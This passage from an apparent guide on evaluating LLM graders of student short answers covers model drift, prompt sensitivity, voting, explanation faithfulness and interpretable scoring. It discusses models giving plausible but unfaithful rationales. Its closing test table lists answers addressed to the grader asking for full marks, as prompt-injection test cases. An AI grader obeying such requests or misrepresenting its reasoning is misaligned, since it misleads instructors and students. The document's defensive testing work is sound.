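*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) measured how often models served through APIs seem to change. The researchers sent a tiny request to 189 endpoints at ten providers every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of a single token, which can reveal changes too small to show up in the text. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these, 34 involved open-weight models, which customers might expect to be stable. Nobody outside the companies could confirm the changes. When the researchers asked, two providers declined to give details, though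 one said it makes changes regularly.

Even a careful accuracy test can become irrelevant when the grader is updated, because the results describe the earlier version. *Silent Updates* (2026) raises the same concern about compliance documents, which may describe a different model from the one customers are using.

Testers can check for a model update by grading a fixed set of answers from every score level several times on the first day, then again on later dates with the same prompt and settings. The first day's runs show how much scores vary without an update. If scores differ more between dates than within a day, the provider has probably changed something. Casabianca and colleagues recommend rescoring the same answers in every scoring period.

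The set needs to be reasonably large because, even if all *n* answers keep their scores, the true share of scores that change could be as high as about 3/*n*, or 3% for 100 answers. The institution should also compare average scores, because an update that makes the grader slightly harsher can matter more than one that changes the same number of scores but raises some and lowers others.

A cheaper check could run between these tests. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that relies on low temperatures, where even a tiny change to a model can visibly alter its output. The paper tests the method on 131 endpoints and reports that it costs a thirtieth as much as the alternatives. Such a check can show that a model has changed, but it can't show whether the scores the model gives have changed too.

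### Prompt wording and neighbouring answers

Two prompts that mean the same to a teacher can produce different scores. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) found that slight changes to a prompt could greatly change a model's score for a single example, though it tested older models as general evaluators, not as graders of student answers. Some models are steadier. In *How Model Size, Temperature, and Prompt Style Affect LLM-Human Assessment Score Alignment* (2025), the larger model's average score stayed between about 3.3 and 3.4 whatever the prompt style or temperature, although a stable average can hide changes in individual scores.

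An institution can test whether prompt wording affects scores by writing five versions of the prompt that a marker would treat as equivalent and grading the same answers with each at a temperature of 0. It should then grade those answers five times with one version for comparison. If scores change on 12% of answers across the five versions and on 2% across five runs of one version, wording accounts for most of the change.

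The choice of prompt wording is still arbitrary even when every student is graded with the same prompt. If the phrase "can't get enough power out of sugar" earns the energy point under three versions of the prompt but not under two others, the rubric probably needs a clearer rule about everyday language.

The order of answers can affect their scores when a system puts several into one prompt to save money, or grades them one after another in the same chat. The model's input then includes the earlier answers, and often its own scores for them, when it scores the next one. Casabianca and colleagues warn that the order of tasks within a prompt can also affect the results. AlGhamdi cites a study by Flodén in which 40% to 45% of letter grades changed when ChatGPT 3.5 graded the same answers repeatedly. AlGhamdi attributes the changes to the shared chat history, but elsewhere says that each grading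 in the study used a new chat, so the cause is unclear.

To measure the effect of grading answers together, an institution can grade each answer alone, then in groups, and then in reshuffled groups so that its position and neighbours change. If the scores depend on the grouping, the safest remedy is to give every answer its own prompt in a new session. This costs more because the model has to process the rubric each time.

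### Majority voting and consistent mistakes

An obvious response to unstable scores is to grade each answer several times and take the most common score. Frohn (2026), in *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy*, tested this at Khan Academy, a non-profit that offers online lessons and assessments. The study used 900 short conversations in which high-school students explained their answers to three mathematics questions, usually in about 15 to 22 words. Each question had two or three criteria. Three trained markers judged every criterion, and their majority verdicts gave 2,100 reference scores.

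Four models, released between December 2025 and March 2026, judged each criterion up to seven times at a temperature of 1. The first column of results shows each model's agreement with itself over seven runs, measured by kappa, and the other columns show its kappa agreement with the markers.

| Model | With itself | With markers: one run at 0 | One run at 1 | Vote of seven at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
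| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.887 | 0.564 | 0.750 | 0.761 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.903 | 0.668 | 0.756 | 0.767 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.942 | 0.708 | 0.701 | 0.714 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.966 | 0.714 | 0.713 | 0.720 |

Each model's repeated scores for the same answer agreed with each other much more closely than with the markers' scores. The repeated scores varied so little that voting could change few results, and increasing the number of votes from one to seven did not significantly improve accuracy.

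Across the four models in Frohn's study, accuracy was significantly higher at a temperature of 1 than at 0, but nearly all of the gain came from the two small GPT models. GPT-5.4 Nano's result is odd. If its verdicts at 1 were this consistent, the most probable output at 0 should usually have led to the same verdicts, and the kappas at the two temperatures should have been close. Frohn doesn't explain the gap. It may be peculiar to these models or this setup, but it is a good reason to test accuracy at the temperature the grader will use rather than assume that a lower temperature is harmless.

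The money needed for voting would have been better spent on a different model. At March 2026 prices, making seven calls to GPT-5.4 for each of 1,000 judgements would have cost about $22.50 and given a kappa of 0.714. Making one call per judgement to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, with a low level of reasoning, cost $3.88 and gave a kappa of 0.794. Turning on a little reasoning in GPT-5.4 raised its kappa from 0.701 to 0.760, but OpenAI lets users adjust that model's temperature only when reasoning is off. An institution may therefore have to choose between a more accurate setting and one with less random variation.

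Repetition cannot remove an error that the grader makes every time, and a formula shows how much it leaves. If a grader's average score for an answer is wrong by *b*, and its scores vary between runs with variance *E*, the expected squared error of the mean of *k* runs is

*b*² + *E*/*k*

Suppose a grader gives the answer about oxygen's "seat on the red cells" 1 point in 90% of runs and the correct 2 points in 10%. Its average score is 1.1, so *b* is 0.9 and *E* is 0.09. The expected squared error is 0.90 for one run and 0.82 for the mean of seven, and averaging more runs cannot bring it below 0.81. Majority voting is worse for this student, because the correct score comes up in 10% of single runs but in only 3% of majority votes over three runs and 0.3% over seven.

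Voting works better on some other tasks. The original experiments, which Frohn cites, reported gains of 4% to 18% on arithmetic and common-sense questions. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), which tested AI agents rather than graders, found that voting over ten runs raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points for Llama, by 2.0 for Claude and not at all for Gemini. Voting helps when a model reaches the right answer more often than any single wrong one, but a grader that misapplies a rubric usually makes the same mistake each time.

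Combining different models can help if they make different mistakes. Frohn reports that Xue and colleagues found five models voting together did better than one model voting five times, although the average QWK was still no higher than 0.60. Zhao and Li's three models all misclassified the same 89 answers, which made up more than half of each model's errors. Averaging all nine scores produced 156 errors, compared with 154 for GPT's three runs.

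### Repeated grading of notebooks and handwritten exams

Two studies from November 2026 repeatedly graded other kinds of real coursework. In *Beyond Unit Tests*, Hajizada, Ansari and Di Caro (2026) graded machine-learning notebooks, which combine code, plots and written analysis. They ran the same homework from 23 students five times through each of four OpenAI models.

| Model | Temperature | Students with the same total on all five runs | Largest range for one student |
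|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | 0 | 65.2% | 1.0 point |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0 | 47.8% | 3.0 points |
| gpt-5-mini | 1 | 13.0% | 6.5 points |
| gpt-5 | 1 | 13.0% | 5.0 points |

The GPT-5 models don't allow a temperature below 1, and Hajizada and colleagues conclude that such models need extra stability checks and human review. Temperature probably explains much of the difference in stability, but the models differ in other ways too, and even gpt-4.1-mini at temperature 0 changed the totals of about half the students. Matching totals on all five runs is also a demanding standard for a homework with 26 questions, because a change in one question's score on any run usually breaks the match.

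AlGhamdi had Claude Code grade 15 handwritten exam papers twice, a week apart. Each run used a new session with the same model version, settings and rubric files, and automatic updates were off. The ICC for a single run was 0.96, in the version that counts a consistent shift in marks between runs as disagreement. A paper's two totals differed by 0.78 marks out of 20 on average and by at most 2. No paper crossed a grade boundary, but with only 15 papers, that is compatible with a true crossing rate of nearly one in five.

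The exam's short written answers, the part closest to short-answer grading, were less stable than the totals. Claude Code gave the same score in both runs to 46 of 60 answers, with an ICC of 0.78. The test also doesn't separate the sources of variation. Claude Code splits papers into batches, and because the second run covered 15 papers instead of 60, most papers were probably batched with different ones.

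Scores in the first run averaged 1.18 marks above AlGhamdi's own grades, and those in the second about 1.4 above, so averaging the two runs' scores would have left almost all of the bias in place.

### A student on the pass mark

Small changes in individual scores can add up to a different result. Suppose the invented grader from the start of this section scores an exam with 20 short answers. Each score rises by one point in 5% of runs and falls by one point in another 5%, independently of the others. A student's usual total is exactly the pass mark.

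This student keeps the same total only if the upward and downward moves cancel out. The probability of *k* moves up, *k* moves down and no change on the other questions, added up over every possible *k*, is

P(same total) = Σ [20! / (*k*! *k*! (20 − 2*k*)!)] × 0.05^(2*k*) × 0.90^(20 − 2*k*) = 0.30

The total therefore changes in 70% of runs. It falls as often as it rises, so the student fails in 35% of runs. A student whose usual total is one point above the pass mark fails in 13% of runs, and one two points above fails in 4%.

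The class's overall results may look stable even though individual results change between runs. A student one point below the pass mark, for example, passes in 35% of runs. An institution that checks only the pass rate could miss that different students are passing each time. It should grade the whole exam several times and count how many students pass in some runs and fail in others.

If the institution grades each answer three times and keeps the middle score, a score changes in only about 1.5% of cases, and the student on the pass mark fails 12% of the time instead of 35%. These figures assume that the usual score is the right one and that changes are independent. Changes caused by a model update would not be independent. If an update had a 5% chance of lowering each score and raised none, the student on the pass mark would have a 64% chance of failing, and grading each answer three times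 with the updated model would not restore the lost points.

### Version control and its limits

The best protection against accidental change is to set everything that affects a score before the accuracy test and leave it unchanged until the last answer has a score. That includes the model version, prompt, rubric, scored examples, temperature, reasoning level and the way the system groups answers. AlGhamdi restricted Claude Code to one model and recorded the software version at the start of the session.

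An institution that uses a hosted model relies on the provider to keep a named version unchanged. The provider may change the processing software without changing the name, and providers eventually withdraw old versions. An institution has much more control if it runs an open-weight model on its own computers, but it then has to maintain the hardware and may have to accept a less accurate model.

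Logs let an institution check later how an answer was graded. Hajizada and colleagues record the model, the time and a hash of the rubric with every graded question. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and almost any edit to the file changes the code. For scores that count, an institution should also keep the student's exact text, the full prompt, the settings and the complete output. These records can prove which rubric the grader received, but a rerun may still produce a different score.

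The institution should therefore store the score as the result, instead of grading the answer again whenever someone opens the record. Storing the score stops it from changing after release, but the original score still depended on chance, and the student on the pass mark still had a 35% chance of failing. If the institution plans to use several runs, it has to decide in advance how many and how to combine them, because otherwise staff could rerun the grader until they got a score they liked.

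After any change to the model, prompt, rubric or settings, the institution should retest the grader on the fixed set of answers before using it to score more students. *Test Before You Deploy* proposes automatic gates that block an update if it misses preset standards. For a grader, those standards should cover agreement with both the reference scores and the old version's scores, because a better model will correct some of the old scores and a worse one could still repeat its own scores perfectly. Even an improvement should not take effect halfway through grading an exam unless the institution regrades everyone.

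## Checking that a score can be justified to instructors and students

To justify a score, someone has to be able to give reasons why the answer deserved it. A stored score and a complete log are not enough, because they show only which score the student received and which rubric the grader used. The grader's own explanation is useful only if it is correct.

### Three requests for an explanation

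People who ask for an explanation may want to know how the grader works in general, why one answer got its score, or how to contest that score. A general description covers the rubric, the model version, the accuracy tests and the known weaknesses, and can be the same for everyone. An explanation of one score has to refer to the student's own words. To contest a score, a student needs an explanation specific enough to dispute and someone with the authority to change the score.

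*Principled Design of Interpretable Automated Scoring for Large-Scale Educational Assessments* (Kim, Hardy and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on explaining automated scores has largely ignored what different people need. An instructor has to defend or overrule a score quickly, so a verdict on each criterion is more useful than an account of how a neural network works. A student needs to know what was missing and where to object, and German examination law gives students a right to the essential reasons for their score. An auditor has to check whether the explanations are believable, which requires the logs, the exact prompt and permission to run the grader on altered answers. An auditor can also find out whether the grader is too harsh on everyday language across all students, which a student can't tell from one score.

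The justification for a score should be both correct and faithful. It is correct if a competent marker who read the rubric and the answer would accept it, and faithful if it names what actually determined the score. Suppose a grader awards a rubric point about energy because the answer is long, but cites a sentence that does earn the point. An instructor could defend the score with this justification because it is correct, but it is unfaithful, and another student who makes the same point in six words may not get the mark.

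### A verdict and a quotation for each criterion

The most direct way to explain a score is to build it from separate verdicts. The grader takes one criterion at a time, looks for a passage that might satisfy it, copies the passage, and decides whether it earns the point. Ordinary code then adds the points. For the partly correct answer to the carbon monoxide question, the record might look like this:

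| Criterion | Passage | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | "less oxygen gets to the muscles" | 1 | This states that less oxygen reaches the muscles. |
| Energy | None | 0 | The answer mentions tiredness but not that respiration releases less energy. |

An instructor can check both rows in seconds, and a student can dispute either of them.

Several recent systems record the evidence behind each score. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) describes exams held as a chat, in which the grader cites the rubric definition it applied and the student statement that triggered it. The system keeps the verdicts from every turn, so an instructor can see when each one changed. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026), which concerns essays, has the model write the evidence first, then the rationale, then the score. When an essay is near the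 boundary between two scores, the model must also explain why the neighbouring score fits less well.

The instructions for an automated grader include decisions about marking. A German prompt in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) tells the model to separate the evidence from the verdict, accept synonyms, give no credit for content that the student denies or rejects, and choose the lower verdict whenever it is in doubt. The last rule may be sensible, but students should know about it because it makes the grader systematically stricter.

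Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, present a more elaborate system called RULERS, which they tested on essays, summaries and other texts. A language model first turns the rubric into a checklist, which the system locks and reuses for every answer. The grader then marks each item as absent (0), partly present (1) or clearly present (2) and cites evidence, and code checks that the evidence follows the rules for that item. For *m* items with verdicts *d*, the share of credit is

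(sum of *d*) / 2*m*

If the grader judged the oxygen criterion clearly present and took "they feel tired" as a partial statement about energy, the share of criteria met would be 3/4. On a two-point scale that is 1.5, which rounds up to full marks. The student would then have a perfect score with one criterion recorded as only "partly present". Designers who allow partial verdicts need to check how rounding affects them.

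As its last step, RULERS adjusts its scores to resemble human ones, using 200 answers that people have scored. Its QWK on a collection of essays was between 0.68 and 0.72 with four language models, while the best of four simpler methods reached between 0.42 and 0.56. The simpler methods had no such adjustment, so this comparison is uneven, although Hong and colleagues report further tests in which the adjustment alone did not explain the gain. The adjustment also makes the final score harder to justify, because it is no longer the sum of the verdicts.

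Finding the right passage is easier than scoring it. In *Short Answer Grading Using One-shot Prompting and Text Similarity Scoring Model*, Yoon (2023) used GPT-3.5 to pick out the passage that answered each part of four school science questions. It chose 195 of 216 passages correctly (90.3%). A second model then compared each passage with accepted answers and gave it 0 or 1 point. The total scores had a QWK of 0.73 with human scores, compared with 0.88 for a BERT model that gave no reasons. Much of that gap probably comes from training, since the BERT model was trained on 5,226 scored answers and Yoon's system on 64. But a reader who saw only the well-chosen passages would have thought the scores were more accurate than they were.

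### Highlighted words

Attribution methods work with graders that give a score without reasons. They assign each word or sentence a number for how much it contributed to the score, and software can show these numbers as highlights.

SHAP, the best-known method, removes parts of the answer and records how the score changes. In the earlier example, the fine-tuned grader assigned probabilities of 14%, 51% and 35% to the three scores for the partly correct answer, so the answer's expected score is about 1.2. The other scores below are invented. Every version of the answer keeps "Carbon monoxide sticks to haemoglobin".

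| Phrases kept | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 |
| "they feel tired" | 0.3 |
| "less oxygen gets to the muscles" | 0.9 |
| Both | 1.2 |

The contribution of a phrase depends on which phrases are already in the answer. Adding the oxygen phrase first raises the score by 0.7, and adding it second raises it by 0.9. SHAP averages over all possible orders, so the oxygen phrase gets 0.8. The tiredness phrase gets the average of 0.1 and 0.3, or 0.2. The contributions add up to 1.0, which is the difference in score between an answer with both phrases and one with neither. An answer with 20 words has more than a million possible combinations of words, so in practice the software estimates the averages from a sample.

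Integrated gradients needs access to the inside of the model. The method starts from an uninformative input, such as one where the numbers that represent the words are all zero, and moves in small steps to the real answer. At each step, it measures how steeply the score responds to each number. If *x_i* is a number in the real answer and *b_i* is its starting value, then

contribution of *i* = (*x_i* − *b_i*) × (average slope of the score with respect to *i* along the path)

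A word's contribution to the score is the sum of the contributions of the numbers that represent it. Customers of a hosted model usually can't use this method, because it requires the model's gradients and the provider doesn't expose them.

Törnqvist, Mahamud and colleagues (2023), in *ExASAG*, compared SHAP and integrated gradients with human judgement. Two people marked the passages that justified a pass or fail in 200 answers from a data-mining course. The course's answers averaged 155 words, which is long for a short answer. The researchers counted a match when the person and the software had both chosen more than half of the words that either had chosen. SHAP matched on 46% of answers and integrated gradients on 45%.

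This test measures whether the highlights look reasonable to a person, which researchers call plausibility. It doesn't measure faithfulness, which is whether the highlights show the words the grader relied on. If a grader relies on the wrong words, a faithful method should highlight those words and score badly.

Highlights also leave the reader to work out much of the reason for a score. They would show that "they feel tired" raised the score slightly, which might alert an auditor that the model gives credit the rubric does not support. But they can't show which criterion the phrase counted towards. They also can't highlight a statement the student never made, so they can't explain the lost energy point to a student who left that statement out.

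### Why a convincing rationale may be unfaithful

A language model can write a fluent rationale for any score, including a wrong one. It generates the rationale the same way it generates the rest of its output. If the model gives the score first, it writes the rationale with the score already fixed. If it writes the rationale first, the rationale can influence the score, but features of the student's answer that the rationale leaves out, such as length or spelling, can still affect the score directly.

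*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that models' explanations of themselves are unlikely to come from introspection, and that a faithful explanation would require separating the decision from the writing of the explanation. It also notes that asking for an explanation can make a model's predictions worse. If an institution tests a grader's accuracy without rationales and then turns them on for students, the measured accuracy may therefore no longer hold.

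A correct diagnosis does not guarantee a matching score. In two examples from *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a study of mathematics solutions, the model identified the student's key error but still gave too many marks. A short-answer grader would make the same mistake if it commented that the student hadn't mentioned energy but still gave a score of 2.

### Three tests of an explanation

An institution can test a grader's explanations without seeing inside the model. It needs a set of answers with explanations, and the ability to edit the answers and grade them again.

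The tester removes a quoted passage to check whether it affected the score. In the correct answer, the grader should quote "Respiration in the muscle cells then releases less energy" as evidence for the energy point. Without that sentence, the grader should award only the oxygen point, and the score should fall from 2 to 1. If the score stays at 2, the grader either didn't need the passage or inferred the missing idea from the rest of the answer.

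The test needs two comparisons, because a score might change after any edit or when an unchanged answer is regraded. Suppose a tester removes the passage quoted in support of each of 100 awarded points, and the grader withdraws 82 of them. It withdraws 9 when a different passage of the same length is removed, and 5 when the original answers are regraded. Most of the quoted passages clearly affected the scores. If removing other passages had led the grader to withdraw 75 points, an instructor would have learned very little from the quotations. *From Plausible to Actionable* also warns against treating a single run as conclusive.

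If a student makes the same point twice, the tester has to remove both statements, because removing only one leaves the point in the answer. Deleting words can also leave a text unlike anything a student would write, which *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) describes as the main drawback of common faithfulness tests. A tester can reduce this problem by replacing the passage with a true sentence that earns no marks, such as "Respiration in the muscle cells also produces carbon dioxide".

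The opposite test changes something that should not matter. In the answer about oxygen's "seat on the red cells", the tester could change "your legs run short of it" to "your arms run short of it". The answer should still earn both points. If it loses the energy point on most runs, the word "legs" affected the score, and a rationale that never mentioned it was incomplete. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) measures this by checking whether the concepts that most affect a model's answers are also the ones in its explanations. The researchers tried it on three language models and two collections of questions, neither of them about grading, and found explanations that were plausible but unfaithful.

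The easiest test is to check that the points in the rationale add up to the score. If an answer gets the oxygen point but not the energy point, the score has to be 1. A program can check every answer this way, without any further grading. Calculating the score from the verdicts in code is even better, because the two then always match. The verdicts then faithfully explain the total, although how the model reached each verdict remains hidden. The verdicts can still be wrong when the total matches, as the step-by-step results of Yan and colleagues showed.

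Auditors sometimes explain a grader's overall behavior by fitting a simple formula to its scores, for example one based on length and key terms. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026), a study of writing assessment, recommends checking how well the formula reproduces the grader's scores before interpreting it. If the formula's predictions often differ from those scores, it doesn't accurately describe the grader.

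### A removal test on classroom transcripts

*From Scoring to Explanations* (Bueno, Bühler and colleagues, 2026) reports a large removal test on a related task, scoring the quality of teachers' feedback from 1 to 7 in 1,230 test segments from transcripts of mathematics lessons. For eight fine-tuned models, SHAP ranked the sentences that contributed most to the score. Nine prompted language models each listed the ten sentences they rated most influential. The researchers removed these sentences one by one and had the same model score the remaining text each time.

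For six of the models, they also removed random sentences of similar length. The figures are the average fall in the score per sentence removed, so a negative figure means the score rose on average.

| Model | How it chose sentences | Chosen sentences | Random sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT base | SHAP | 0.022 | 0.008 |
| BERT large | SHAP | 0.033 | 0.008 |
| DeBERTa V3 large | SHAP | 0.005 | −0.006 |
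| Llama 3.1 8B | Its own list | 0.017 | −0.008 |
| Mistral Small | Its own list | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Qwen3 235B | Its own list | 0.039 | −0.004 |

Bueno and colleagues conclude that SHAP is substantially more faithful than language models' own explanations, but the table supports a weaker conclusion. The chosen sentences mattered more than random ones for every model, though only barely for Mistral Small, and the largest effect came from Qwen3's own list. SHAP and the lists were also used to explain different models, so a difference in effect may come from the models rather than the method.

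When the researchers removed the sentences a language model had chosen, the fine-tuned models' scores changed less than when they removed the sentences SHAP had chosen. But a language model's list could accurately reflect its own scoring and still be a poor guide to another model's. The two methods picked mostly different sentences, with only one or two out of ten in common on average.

All the effects were small. For BERT large, removing ten sentences of average effect would lower the score by a third of a point on the seven-point scale. Part of the reason may be that a lesson has many sentences, and their effects can cancel out. The scores were also inaccurate. The best fine-tuned model was off by 0.96 points on average, the same as a program that gave every segment the same score, and all the prompted models did worse. An explanation of such scores can be faithful but of little use to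 a teacher. Short answers would be a fairer test, because whether an answer meets a criterion often depends on a single phrase.

### The trustworthy rubric judge

In October 2026, Nagl proposed a design for grading law exams called the trustworthy rubric judge. A language model applies a rubric, code does the checks that code can do, and an examiner decides. The design has seven safeguards:

1. The examiner writes or reviews a rubric for the particular question and fixes it before grading. It credits arguments and not bare results, and has separate paths for alternative solutions.
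2. The model quotes a passage for every credit, and a program confirms that the passage is in the answer. A false quotation counts as a fault in the system and never costs the candidate points.
3. Before use, the examiner's team tries answers with known outcomes. A blank answer must score near zero, a paraphrase must keep its credit, and an answer that has lost its decisive reason must lose credit.
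4. The team grades a sample several times, with different models and versions of the rubric, to see how much each contributes to the variation in scores.
5. The team compares the model's scores with those of people who graded independently, and accepts more than one score where more than one is defensible.
6. The examiner reads every script. The system flags contradictions, unforeseen solutions, failed quotations and scores near the pass mark, however confident the model is.
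7. The system logs the model's original proposal and every change a person makes, with the reason. The log distinguishes a corrected verdict from a change to the rubric and from an individual decision.

Nagl concedes that, for the second safeguard, a program can check only whether a quoted passage exists, not whether it means what the model takes it to mean or whether it justifies the points. If a student writes "It is a myth that less oxygen reaches the muscles", a grader could quote the last five words and award the oxygen point, and the quotation would pass the check. When a student has left something out, there is no passage to quote, so the grader has to give a reason instead.

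Separate verdicts can also miss an error that invalidates the whole answer. Nagl describes a Polish study in which a language model, given the exam committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis, gave three AI-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The committee had failed all three for fundamental errors, with 8 to 37 points. In a short answer, a student might earn the oxygen point and then add that muscles work better with less oxygen. The two-point rubric doesn't specify whether the grader should take the point back.

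Each safeguard has support from law or from research in other fields, but nobody has tested them together. Tests are also missing for alternative solutions, follow-on errors and examiners' response to confident mistakes, and nobody has shown that a correction to the rubric would be applied consistently to every script. A first study on one German exam is in preparation. Nagl also works on rubric judges and acknowledges that this may bias the review in their favour.

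The design should be easier to apply to short answers, which have fewer criteria and less room for alternative arguments. An examiner can also read a two-sentence answer in a few seconds. But if the examiner reads every answer and forms a view before seeing the model's score, as Nagl recommends, the automated grader saves little time. Its main benefits in that case are a second opinion and a written record.

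### What students think when they know more about the grader

In *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders*, Orgill, Rice and colleagues (2026) tested whether information about a grader changes students' attitudes to it. The participants were taking an introductory computing course for non-specialists at a large public US university. For a little extra credit, they explained short pieces of code in plain English, and a grader built on GPT-4 marked the explanations and gave written feedback.

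The researchers randomly assigned the students to two groups. The 74 students in the control group were told only that an AI system would grade their work. The 81 in the treatment group read that the grader had been developed with real student answers, was about as accurate as human graders, graded on overall meaning rather than keywords, and was occasionally wrong. They then took a short quiz on this information. They also saw, beside each question, the grader's accuracy on earlier answers and the number of answers behind that figure.

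Afterwards, both groups rated statements from −2 (disagree) to 2 (agree). These are six of the nine that the researchers compared:

| Statement, shortened | Treatment | Control | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grading was accurate | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.03 |
| The feedback helped me improve | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| I like this grader | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| I am satisfied overall | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
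| I would like it to help me prepare for exams | 1.07 | 0.95 | 0.37 |
| I would like it to grade my exams | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

The *p* value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the information had no effect. Only the accuracy rating had a *p* value below the usual threshold of 0.05 (*p* = 0.027). If the information had no effect and the nine comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one *p* value this low would still be about 22% (1 − 0.973⁹). The treatment group had also just read a claim that the grader was as accurate as people and answered a quiz question about it, so some students may simply have repeated the claim.

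The information didn't make students more willing to have the grader mark their exams. Both groups were already fairly positive, perhaps because their course used another automated grader and let them appeal its decisions. Similar shares of each group, 26% with the information and 30% without, complained in written comments that the grader was too strict. The groups' scores on a short test before and after the activity didn't differ significantly.

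Both groups received the same feedback, so the experiment tested general information about the grader rather than better reasons for individual scores. It measured whether students believed the grader was accurate, but not whether they could tell when it was wrong. A reassuring statement could make students less likely to challenge a mistake.

The evidence also didn't fully support some of the information. The researchers aimed for an accuracy above 80% on at least 20 answers per question, but with 20 answers, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. High accuracy also doesn't establish that a grader ignores keywords. Testing that requires answers that use the right words to say the wrong thing. An institution can give students more to check by publishing the rubric or by showing them the solutions, as one exam in Illinois did.

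### What an inspectable grader costs in accuracy

Another solution is to use a grader whose calculation anyone can follow. González Maestre, Cubero Juánez and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Reproducibility-Focused Evaluation Pipeline for Automatic Short-Answer Grading*, trained three simple classifiers on 2,940 answers from education students in Spain. The students defined ten concepts, such as density and prime number, and the classifiers decided whether each definition was correct, with accuracy between about 0.82 and 0.88. Each classifier uses a visible weight for each word, so an instructor can see which words raised or lowered a score.

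That makes the explanation faithful but not necessarily acceptable. A grader that weighed key terms would probably give the fluent wrong answer about carbon monoxide a high score. Its explanation would be accurate, but no instructor could defend it. Word weights may be enough for a one-line definition, where a few terms carry most of the meaning, but they can't represent a reversed chain of causes.

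Kim and colleagues try to keep the calculation visible without reducing an answer to its words. They require explanations to describe the real calculation and to start from things a person can identify in the answer. Each step also has to be clear enough for a person to take over. Their grader, AnalyticScore, begins with a language model that reads many students' answers and lists about 15 common statements. For each new answer, a model labels every statement as fully present, partly present or absent. A simple formula adds a weight for each label and compares the total with fixed thresholds:

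evidence = *w*(statement 1, its label) + *w*(statement 2, its label) + ...

Suppose that, for the carbon monoxide question, a total of at least 1.5 earns one point and at least 3.5 earns two. The partly correct answer gets 0.3 for carbon monoxide binding to haemoglobin, 2.0 for less oxygen reaching the muscles, and 0.6 for a partial statement about energy. The total is 2.9, so the score is 1. An instructor who thinks "they feel tired" fully states the energy idea can change that label from partial to full, and the student can see that the dispute is about this label. If the change raises the weight for the energy idea to 1.8, the total becomes 4.1 and the score becomes 2.

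The researchers tested AnalyticScore on ten school questions with between about 1,000 and 1,450 scored training answers each. These are the average QWKs with human scores:

| Grader | Science | Informational reading | Literature | All ten questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnalyticScore | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Fine-tuned Llama with rubric | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4.1 with scored examples | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
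| Second human | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

Making the grader inspectable lowered accuracy by 0.06 on average, and by less in science than in reading. But AnalyticScore was more accurate overall than GPT-4.1, whose reasoning nobody can inspect, so an opaque grader is not necessarily more accurate. A current model might change that result.

The labels are the weakest part of AnalyticScore, because a language model assigns them and nobody can follow how. Kim and colleagues had seven people label 150 answer-statement pairs, and compared the majority's labels with those of a small Llama model that they had fine-tuned for the task. Agreement, measured by QWK, was 0.90 in science, 0.81 in literature and 0.72 in informational reading. The model was poor at recognising partly present statements, scoring between 0.20 and 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1 that counts both missed and false labels. The statements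 also come from what students tend to write rather than from the rubric, so an instructor has to check that each one deserves its weight.

The loss of accuracy is worthwhile only if people use the extra information. If an opaque grader gets 150 of 1,000 scores wrong and an inspectable one gets 180 wrong, the inspectable grader leaves fewer wrong scores only if reviewers correct at least 31 more errors with it than with the opaque one. Kim and colleagues didn't measure how many errors reviewers find. An institution could measure this by giving half of its reviewers the scores and the grading steps and the other half only the scores, with the same known mistakes in both sets.

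Most instructors don't have 1,000 scored answers to each question, so it is more practical for them to prompt a model for a verdict and a quotation on each criterion, and to add the points with code. A student can then contest a specific verdict or quotation. The instructor still has to check the verdicts, and should not tell the student that the model's written reasons describe how it decided.

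## Testing misleading answers and unequal treatment of students

A grader can do well on an ordinary test set and still give points to answers that deserve none, or score some groups of students too low or too high, because an average can hide both faults. If five of 1,000 test answers are bare lists of key terms and the grader gives all five full marks, its exact agreement with the markers drops by only half a percentage point. An average over 1,000 students can also hide harsh scores for 100 who are still learning the language of the test.

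Misleading answers may also become more common once the grader is in use. Williamson, drawing on earlier research, warns that students are likely to change how they write when they know that software will score them, and that they can start to game an initially unbiased grader as they learn how it works. Testing the grader on answers written for a human reader can't detect these changes.

### Test answers to prepare

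Students write too few misleading answers for testing, so the institution has to write its own. These examples are for the carbon monoxide question, which has marking points on oxygen and energy.

| Kind of answer | Example | Correct score |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | No text | 0 |
| Meaningless | Glorp wex tandle frim. | 0 |
| Key terms without a claim | Haemoglobin, oxygen, muscles, respiration, energy. | 0 |
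| Copied question | Carbon monoxide binds to haemoglobin more strongly than oxygen does, which makes it harder to exercise. | 0 |
| True but irrelevant | Plants use light to make sugar from carbon dioxide and water. | 0 |
| Correct, then contradicted | Less oxygen reaches the muscles. The muscles actually get more oxygen than usual. | 0, if the rubric cancels contradicted points |
| Unusual wording | The answer about oxygen's "seat on the red cells" | 2 |
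| Spelling errors | Les oxigen gets to the mussels, so resperation in the cells relises less enegy. | 2 |
| Addressed to the grader | A request for full marks, with no biology | 0 |
| Partly correct, then addressed to the grader | One correct point, followed by the same request | 1 |

Two markers should score these answers without knowing what the answers are meant to test. If the markers disagree about how to score the contradiction, the rubric needs a rule for it before anyone can call the automated grader's score wrong.

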